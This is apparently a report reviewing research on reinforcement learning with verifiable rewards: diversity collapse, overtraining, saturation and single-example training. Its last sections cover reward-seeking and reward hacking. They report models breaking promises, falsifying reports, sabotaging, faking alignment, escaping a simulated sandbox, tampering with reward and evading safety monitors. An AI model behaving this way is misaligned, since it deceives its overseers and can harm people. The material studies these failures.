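*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study by Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon, gives the main evidence that a behaviour can survive training even though the reward ignores it. They gave 1,418 harmful requests from five collections to six models trained with RLVR, and to the same models before that training. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after RLVR, while it rose by 24.8 points in two models trained on worked examples instead.

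The average combines models that changed in different directions. On the largest collection, with 1,000 requests, the harmful share rose in four of the six models. The two that improved both came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised model that had responded harmfully to 62.6% of these requests and so had few guardrails to lose. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, nearly four standard errors, while the other three increases were small enough to be noise. Its rate barely changed on the other four collections. The two models trained on worked examples from the same starting model reached 27.5% and 50.3% on the largest collection, so RLVR did much less damage.

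RLVR also improved the model much less than training on worked examples did. After RLVR, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one extra problem, while the models trained on worked examples reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A fairer comparison would match the methods by how much the model had learned.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They treat a response as one of several possible paths. On a given prompt, path r succeeds with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). Training with a KL penalty of weight β has the ideal optimum described earlier, with w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) as the multiplier for path r. The resulting change in average safety is

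Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the mean are taken over the original model's paths. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Suppose instead that half the paths succeed, and that 80% of those are safe, compared with 100% of the rest. Safety starts at 90%. As training removes the failing paths, it falls to 80%.

The researchers prove that when independence fails, safety can change by at most √χ², where χ² is another measure of the distance between the trained and original models. This bound can be too loose to help. If half the original paths succeed and training keeps only those, χ² is 1, so the bound is 100 percentage points. The researchers' training runs used a β of 0.0001 or 0.001, small enough for the ideal optimum to remove nearly every failing path.

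The argument holds only if each path has fixed probabilities of success and safety and training reaches the exact optimum. A more serious limitation is that it treats each prompt separately. A request for help with a crime has no mathematical answer to check, so g is zero on every path and the formula predicts no change. The danger is that training on mathematics changes the model's answer to the harmful request because both prompts use the same weights, as in the multiplication experiment of Li and colleagues. The theory does not cover this effect, so the case for RLVR's safety depends on the measurements.

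Those measurements compare only the starting and final models. Cho and colleagues trained three of the six RLVR models themselves, with early stopping, and took the other three from earlier projects. The tests also use fixed lists of requests, with no search for wording that would get past a particular model's refusals. Tu and colleagues cite several studies in which such attacks succeeded against reasoning models at high rates.

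## What happens when training continues after most problems are solved?

When a model solves a problem 95% of the time, about a third of its groups of eight attempts still contain a failure, and each of those groups changes the weights. Late in a run, many updates therefore come from problems the model can already solve. Some researchers find that these updates narrow the model's range of solutions and add little accuracy. Others report test scores that keep rising long after the training reward has levelled off.

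### How sampling favours the commonest solution

Suppose a geometry problem has two correct methods. The model uses coordinates in 30% of its attempts and a classical construction in 5%, and it fails in the other 65%. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe what GRPO does in such a case in four steps:

1. A group of eight attempts contains, on average, 2.4 coordinate solutions and 0.4 constructions. About two thirds of groups contain no construction at all.
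2. Every correct answer in a group gets the same advantage, so the coordinate method receives about six times as much reinforcement in total.
3. The update makes coordinates more common, so the next group contains more of them. The gap between the two methods widens faster as it grows.
4. Once the construction has fallen to 1% of attempts, it appears in only about 8% of groups. In the others, coordinates gain probability partly at its expense.

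The reward doesn't prevent this, because it scores both methods the same. It can happen even when the methods start out equally likely. In a toy model with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues gave each the same initial probability. One happened to be sampled more often early on, and GRPO amplified that lead until the others had almost vanished.

They call the last stage irreversible, which is slightly too strong. A construction that is the only success in its group gets a large advantage and can recover. But if coordinates already solve the problem nearly every time, a construction that works is just one of eight passes and gets no advantage, so training doesn't bring it back. Losing the construction only does harm on problems where coordinates fail.

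### A higher average with fewer problems solved

These steps explain how a model stops using a method, but not how it stops being able to solve a problem. GRPO reinforces a rare success whenever one appears, so updates on a problem should on average make the model better at it. The loss presumably comes from updates on other problems, which change the same weights. For example, if training on one geometry problem teaches the model to try coordinates everywhere, it may stop solving another that needs a construction.

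Suppose the model initially solves the first problem in 60% of attempts and the second in 5%. After training, it always solves the first and never solves the second. The table gives the average chance of solving a problem at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 50% |
| 8 | 66.8% | 50% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50% |

The trained model does better than the original with one or two attempts but worse with three or more. Researchers call this pattern diversity collapse.

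Small tests can't establish that training lowers pass@64. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps of training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls the result decisive. The test had 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 comes from a single problem.

### Overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a definition and a larger experiment. They call an update overtraining, relative to a chosen metric, if the problem it concerns already contributes almost as much to that metric as it can. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises its pass@k at the rate

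k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

Pass@1 rises with p, the model's probability of solving a problem in one attempt, at a constant rate of 1, so any increase in p helps. For pass@256, the rate is 256 when p is zero but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one eighth. Further training on a problem that the model already solves in one of eight attempts therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256. Judged by pass@256, most updates in ordinary RLVR are overtraining, even during the first pass through the data.

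That conclusion depends on the metric. For someone who uses only the model's first answer, a rise in the success rate on a problem from one in eight to seven in eight is a large improvement. The calculation also leaves out any effect of an update on other problems, so results from actual training runs matter more.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, the model showed ordinary overfitting, with success on the training problems rising from 68.7% to 77.1% while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

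The outputs also narrowed. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench (competition problems) and Minerva Math (undergraduate science and mathematics), rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

### Problems gained and lost

Yue and colleagues (2025) interpreted such falls as evidence that RLVR teaches no reasoning beyond what the original model could do. Chen and colleagues reply that a net fall can hide gains. They gave the model 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from outside the training set. Before training, it solved 711 at least once but not the other 265. After two passes, it solved 70 of those 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

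Luck accounts for some of these changes. If training doesn't change the model's tiny chance of solving a problem, a single success in 512 attempts is equally likely to occur before or after training. The chance that five successes all occur after training is about 3%. Of the 70 early gains, 43 rest on one correct answer and three on five or more. Of the 152 lost problems, the original model had solved 32 at least five times. The evidence that training makes the model worse at some problems is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it lets the model solve new ones.

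In another experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. GRPO ignores groups with no successes, so they gave each failed attempt a reward of −1. On problems with no successes, the model therefore learned only what to avoid. Training on only these problems raised pass@256 above its starting level on the difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the success rate. This is the best evidence that training on solved problems causes the narrowing.

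The proposed method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@16. It gives problems with zero, one, two and three successes in eight attempts relative weights of 67, 23, 7 and 2, and skips problems with four or more. It builds on an existing technique, W-RF, which gives successes less weight than failures.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
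|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| W-RF with gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Gating lowers pass@1 by one or two points and restores pass@256 to its starting level. On these benchmarks, it prevents losses but adds little, and stopping early achieves much of the same effect. Pass@256 rose by ten points on AIME 2025, but that is three problems out of 30.

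### Fast and slow saturation

The speed at which a model masters its training problems may indicate what it is learning from them. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, define the saturation step as the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, under three kinds of weak supervision:

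- scarce data, with as few as eight training problems
- noisy rewards, where a fraction of problems had the model's own commonest wrong answer as the official solution
- rewards without any answer key, based either on the model's confidence or on agreement with the majority of its own answers

The table shows results for eight mathematics problems. Gains are in percentage points, and the science test is outside the training subject.

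| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain before saturation | Best further gain on MATH-500 | Science gain before saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 | 3.9 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models generalise when reward and test performance rise together for a long time, and that models which saturate quickly have memorised their answers. The comparison between Qwen and Llama fits this conclusion, but the comparison between the two Qwen models fits less well, because the one that saturated sooner gained slightly more on MATH-500, though less in science. Qwen's gains on MATH-500 are also hard to interpret because Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many of the benchmark's problems when given only part of their text.

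The noisy rewards provide better evidence of memorisation. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved when up to 70% of the official answers were wrong. Llama's test scores fell when 50% were wrong, but in mathematics its training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of noise, which means it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

Long training without an answer key was risky for nearly every model. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in all settings. Rewarding agreement worked only for the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while in science, then collapsed after 500 steps as it came to give the same answer every time.

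Llama saturated quickly even though its answers were more varied than Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in saturation to faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. They used a language model to judge faithfulness, and in mathematics it rated Llama's correct answers much lower than Qwen's. Faithfulness explains less in the other domains. Nearly all models gave faithful answers in science, and Llama and Qwen were similarly faithful on graph puzzles, so the researchers had to separate the models by measuring variety among only the faithful answers.

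They then tried to repair Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning began. They trained one version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then trained each version on 43,500 solved problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution. Learning from full reasoning made the model's answers more faithful, delayed saturation and was necessary for substantial progress. Adding the mathematical text produced the best results under all three kinds of supervision. So preparation affects whether reinforcement learning generalises, but faithfulness may not be the reason, because worked reasoning also teaches a model new methods and makes its answers longer.

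### Training reward that does not carry over

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, investigated which part of a model's weight changes produces its test accuracy. The weights of each layer form a matrix, or table of numbers, and so do the changes that training makes to them. Any matrix is a sum of "rank-1" matrices, each formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. Every ten training steps, the researchers kept only the largest rank-1 part of the accumulated change, discarded the rest, and resumed training.

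Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the Countdown number puzzle and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school word problems, replacing the weights every ten steps to discard some of the changes made by training. These runs earned clearly less training reward than ordinary GRPO, but their test accuracy was only slightly different. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting, because the discarded changes raised the reward without a matching gain on new problems. Replacing the weights may instead have lowered the reward by disrupting training.

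Ye and colleagues took four finished models trained with RLVR alone and replaced each model's total weight change with its largest rank-1 part, scaled up to the size of the original change. All four models then scored about four points lower on a safety test, and their general knowledge also declined. The researchers infer that the smaller, discarded parts of the change preserve these abilities. But the scaling could have caused the damage by itself, because it pushed the weights so far in one direction.

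Comparing the rewards of different runs is even less informative. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math models 58 times on different selections of problems. They ranked problems by how strongly each activated 46 parts of the network that seem to matter for reasoning. The table gives some results for the 7-billion-parameter model. GSM8K is a set of school word problems.

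| Training problems | Final training reward | GSM8K | Minerva | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR, an existing curated set | 0.775 | 85.4% | 21.2% | 15.4% |
| Random tenth of the pool | 0.470 | 83.8% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| Tenth with the lowest activation | 0.265 | 85.8% | 22.5% | 14.9% |
| Whole pool | 0.200 | 83.7% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The correlation between training reward and test accuracy was −0.18 across all runs and +0.03 across the averages for the seven selections. Training on the whole pool gave a lower reward than training on the low-activation problems, and the worst Minerva score of any selection, although *CircuitLens* describes the low-activation problems as having both the lowest reward and the best generalisation.

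The lack of correlation is not surprising, because a model earns less reward on harder problems whether or not it is learning from them. A team should therefore not choose training data by picking the set with the highest reward. The result does not show whether rising reward within one run, on a fixed set of problems, indicates progress.

### Learning from a single problem

The most striking evidence for continuing training comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. One problem was to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before this training, the model could already do everything except the last step, a cube root. Its most common answer was 12.7, which was accurate, but the official answer was 12.8.

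Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% and the average over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave an average of 35.9%. Accuracy on the single problem was close to 100% before step 100, but the test scores kept improving. The average rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 for the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 for a geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalisation.

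The model can keep learning because it never solves the training problem on every attempt. Each step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight attempts at each. At 99% accuracy, about ten of the 128 copies still have at least one failed attempt and produce an update. Training also included an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its word choice. Without it, test scores improved little after about step 150.

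The model eventually overfit. After 1,400 to 1,800 steps, its answers to the training problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and at step 1,860 it still scored 74% on MATH-500.

Much of the improvement has little to do with the training problem. Training with only the entropy bonus, and no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 63.4%. The untrained model often gave its answers in the wrong format, and Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gains to correcting this, whether the model trained on one problem or many. They also reported the best checkpoint on each benchmark, which inflates the scores a little. A control with every training term switched off scored 39.8%, although its weights should not have changed from those of the untrained model.

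The result also does not show that training past saturation improves a model more than ordinary training can. With 1,209 problems, test scores stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, before the training reward had saturated. The model trained on one problem took longer to reach about the same level. Its training reward saturated early because one problem is easy to master.

Other models benefited less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on one problem and to 19.8% after training on 1,209. Rahman and colleagues also found little improvement after saturation in most of their runs. Their stated training objective has no entropy bonus, which may partly explain this.

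Later studies have extended the result but have not settled how it works. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six problems, one at a time, with a reward computed from the model's own outputs. This usually gave the highest reward to wrong answers, but two unseen problems still went from wrong to right. The researchers suggest that training makes the model commit to answers it already favours, which helps when those answers are correct, but two test problems are too few to show how often that happens. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), however, the "One-Shot RL" baseline often plateaued early,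 and it did worse than GRPO on most benchmarks.

### Long runs that kept improving

Nvidia has taken the opposite approach, training for a long time on many problems. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding, and scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put the answer between the required tags.

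The researchers trained the model in eight stages. When they extended the first stage with the same settings, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. Later, the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop, so they added a penalty for that. When validation scores fell or stalled, they often performed a "hard reset", in which they replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates. Without resets, the KL penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point, until it blocks further learning.

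Several other measures kept the model's attempts varied. The researchers sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. At a low temperature, the reward and the AIME score both declined early in training. They also kept a small KL penalty and allowed rare words to gain probability faster than usual. Finally, they discarded prompts on which all attempts passed or all failed, so the model kept training on problems it solved only some of the time.

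These results show that long training can keep improving accuracy on the first attempt. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues reported pass@k for large k, so both models may have lost the ability to solve some problems that they could once solve given many attempts. Nvidia's validation set also included parts of the final benchmarks, so Nvidia decided when to intervene partly based on problems that it later used to measure success.

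More recent comparisons also found that plain GRPO declined where a modified version did not. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) doubled the training of two small Qwen3 models, to 600 and 500 steps. With plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and then fell, but it kept rising when the algorithm gave less credit to certain suspect tokens within correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), models kept improving for longer on many benchmarks with a more detailed reward than with a pass-or-fail one.

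### Enough successes to learn from

In the runs that kept improving, the model still had informative failures, and the researchers took steps to keep its attempts varied. Harder problems can supply the failures, but the model must also solve them occasionally. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this in small synthetic models that had to learn to change their approach after a failure. Whether they learned depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with the new action.

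If a new approach succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. A run with 1,000 groups will have about eight of these on average, but a run with 100 groups may well have none. Near the threshold, the synthetic models' results depended on luck, so a single run could make training look better or worse than it was. The largest of these models had only 85 million parameters.

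*PRISM* (2026) found that larger models can make progress from very rare successes. It tracked code problems on which Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, had a measured pass rate of zero before reinforcement learning. The pass rate on these problems rose steadily during training. The model may have had a small chance of solving them from the start, and it may also have learned from related problems.

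Larger groups of attempts are more likely to include a rare method. A method the model uses in 1% of attempts appears in about 8% of groups of eight but 47% of groups of 64. *BroRL* (2025) shows mathematically that correct answers outside the sample can lose probability during an update, and that this effect shrinks as groups grow. In its simulations, the total probability of correct answers did not drop when groups were large enough.

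## Does long training teach a model to seek reward itself?

A shortcut such as listing the trains' labels works on one kind of puzzle. A model could also learn to work out what its grader (any process that scores its output, including a verifier) will reward and then do that, which works on every task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. By its definition, a model seeks reward to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

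Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, though people often confuse them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes them with examples. A well-known game-playing program steered its boat in circles because this earned points. It was hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considers hard-coding the expected outputs, but decides against it because a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward without hacking. If it hard-codes them because it expects this will earn more reward, it is doing both, and if it writes the program without thinking about graders, it is doing neither.

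The model that avoids cheating only because the grader might catch it gives correct answers. The accepted-error share q can be zero throughout its training, and a stricter test suite would find nothing wrong. Training can't correct it either, because its answers earn the same reward as those of a model that aims to write a working program. The two models behave differently only when the first one concludes that nobody is grading, or that the grader is easy to fool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, therefore warns that reward-seeking could cause failures outside training even if the grader had been perfect. It compares the problem to a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, which looked the same as seeking the coin.

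### Setting two beliefs against each other

Some models write openly about their graders in their reasoning. In one test, a user asked a checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts but reasoned about graders in only 30 to 32%, so reading the reasoning alone would miss some cases.

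Telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't work well as a test either, because capable models recognise that they are being tested. One model in the study reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed before they tested it. They fine-tuned it on invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, that described a world in which the grader rewarded a certain style of code. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the model could not pass the test by imitation. The main experiments used three choices of Python style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension".

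Early trials with a single belief failed because a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and complied.

The solution was to give the grader an opponent. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the grader gap is

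R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, whatever its default style, and positive for one that follows the grader. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents, split equally between the two parties. The party opposing the grader was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little to a coding model, a fictional European law.

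Shares near 0 or 1 have little room to move, so the researchers used log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), for most comparisons. Changes from 46% to 54% and from 90% to 98% are both eight percentage points, but the first is 0.32 in log-odds and the second is 1.69.

The log-odds version also makes clear what the gap measures. Suppose that a party's preference shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, g for the grader and d for its opponent, and that b is the model's own taste. The log-odds of a comprehension are b + g − d in the first copy and b − g + d in the second, so the gap is

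2(g − d).

The model's own preferences cancel out, so the gap measures how much more the grader matters than its opponent. A gap of zero can therefore mean that neither matters or that both matter equally.

The researchers checked the method by training three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: users, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the version had been trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. In a gpt-oss-120b model, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points. A version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which is consistent with Redwood's view that it had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

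### What grew during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints from a training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap between them stayed comparatively flat. If the late checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, these other gaps should have widened too, so that explanation is unlikely.

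Style preferences are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

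| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The two checkpoints differed in a similar way on a second task, in which the model faces consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

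The experiment clearly shows a change in how much the model's decision depended on the grader, but it doesn't establish that the rise from 40% to 87% reflects growing dishonesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its level before fine-tuning, perhaps because they drew the model's attention to honesty. In the late checkpoint, the documents describing rewards for completion left the rate roughly unchanged.

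The 9% figure helps to rule out the possibility that training gave o3 only a strong drive to finish tasks, with no interest in graders. A model with only that drive would break its promise whichever documents it had read. The late checkpoint almost always kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished.

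All of this evidence comes from one training run of a closed model, and the honesty test compares only two points in that run. The researchers also say they cannot rule out that the documents about the grader were more persuasive in some way they did not notice. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of a similar trend in Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. That model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easier to hack from those that were harder, and this distinction became clearer during training. Its unwritten reasoning about graders also increased. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

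### No such effect in Olmo 3

The first independent replication did not find the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), written by a participant in a training course on AI safety research, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The code, the documents and every output are public, so others can check this result in a way that they can't check the one on o3.

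Olmo 3 was one of the models that listed train labels in Helff and colleagues' experiments, so it has probably learned to hack at least one kind of task. By Meinke's distinction, it seems to be a reward hacker that doesn't seek reward. The two results need not conflict, because the models differ in several ways that could matter.

One factor is the amount of training. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the team produced Olmo 3.1 by continuing the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU hours, roughly seven times what Nvidia used for its long run with a much smaller model. OpenAI doesn't publish the figure for o3, but it is presumably far larger. The extra training did roughly double how often Olmo mentions in its reasoning that it may be under evaluation. This is relevant because a model can hardly try to please a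 grader without noticing that it is being tested, although noticing a test doesn't mean that it is trying to please the grader.

The method also requires the model to have a clear concept of its grader. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to have sharper concepts of users, developers and graders. Even in their own experiments, the models often failed to recall the new beliefs in some coding environments. A smaller model might learn the documents as isolated facts and never connect them with its own situation, in which case its gap would be zero even if it sought reward. The gap would also be zero if Olmo gave the grader and its opponent equal weight.

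Running the method on an open model with many checkpoints and a wider range of training tasks could settle much of this. Until then, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during RLVR comes mainly from o3. Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking is stronger than the Olmo result supports, at least for open models trained at this scale.

### Why training might favour it

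Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if attempts that show it receive higher rewards on average than other attempts at the same problem. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts mention the grader in their reasoning. These attempts pass 60% of the time and the rest pass 50% of the time. The average pass rate is then 51%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. GRPO's formula gives the attempts that mention the grader an average advantage of (0.60 − 0.51) / 0.5 = +0.18, and the others −0.02.

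A simpler kind of training shows how a small advantage accumulates. If the model learns to imitate only its accepted attempts, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. Odds that start at one to nine become even after about 12 rounds. Training makes the trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the higher pass rate. For example, the model might tend to think about graders when it is working more carefully, and training would then make such thoughts more common.

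A general habit has a further advantage when training covers many kinds of task. If 100 rounds are spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, a shortcut that works on only one kind is favoured in five rounds, which multiplies its odds by about 2.5. A habit that helps equally on all of them is favoured in all 100 rounds, which multiplies its odds by about 83 million, so it could take over even if it started out extremely rare. These numbers hold only if practice on one kind of task carries over fully to the others and the advantage never shrinks, so they greatly exaggerate the effect.

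In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if reward-seeking is rarer at the start, enough extra diversity can make it dominant. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires diversity to grow by a roughly constant factor. This could explain the difference between o3 and Olmo if OpenAI trained o3 on a wider range of tasks than Ai2 used for Olmo, but nobody has yet tested that with real models.

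Training could also favour general habits other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that all lead to high reward, and argues that nothing makes it especially likely among them. For instance, a drive to complete the task by any means would earn the same reward in most coding environments. The essay also considers it far from certain that any of these motivations will emerge, partly because developers can change training so that well-intentioned models earn just as much reward.

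Arguments of this sort have mostly been qualitative. In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a way to quantify them, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a formal framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. The researchers report that they verified it on several training pipelines. The framework is meant to help developers fix the cause of a problem. For example, the reward needs fixing if thoughts about graders spread because they help the model to pass, but changing the reward might achieve little if those thoughts spread only because they accompany careful work.

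### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

A model that has learned to pursue reward by cheating might also misbehave in situations unlike its training tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious people, fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, although the training had rewarded none of these. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made its chat answers acceptable, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

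Three measures did help: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With this technique, the model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns to act against its instructions when it does. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy and cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which unwanted generalisation remained.

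The effect also appears in models from developers other than Anthropic. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute on open models. One of the most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned about the hacks from invented documents before reinforcement learning. The absence of reward-seeking in Olmo 3 therefore doesn't guarantee that Olmo models will avoid other consequences of hacking.

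Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2026, after several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes training a large model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had judged hackable. The researchers then tested it in security exercises in which another language model simulated the computer systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get past safety monitoring so it could cheat.

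The model did not behave like that in the security exercises before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The public models had also been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the faulty environments are a more likely cause than the length of training. But they had also received alignment training, which Anthropic found can reduce reward hacking considerably, so this comparison doesn't isolate one cause. Because every environment in the experiment was hackable, it also doesn't show how small a share of hackable environments would be enough to do similar damage.

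The model misbehaved when doing so could earn a high score, but it appeared well aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not have paid off in a higher score. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of reward-seeking beyond the task at hand. This pattern fits reward-seeking better than general malice, and it means the model would have passed many standard safety tests.

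### Three days of training undone

Anthropic had seen a milder version of the problem in an ordinary training run. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its replies and code comments. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had started writing these notes on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to pile up disclaimers and caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

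The company returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training. It then changed the environments so that the model would not relearn the habits.

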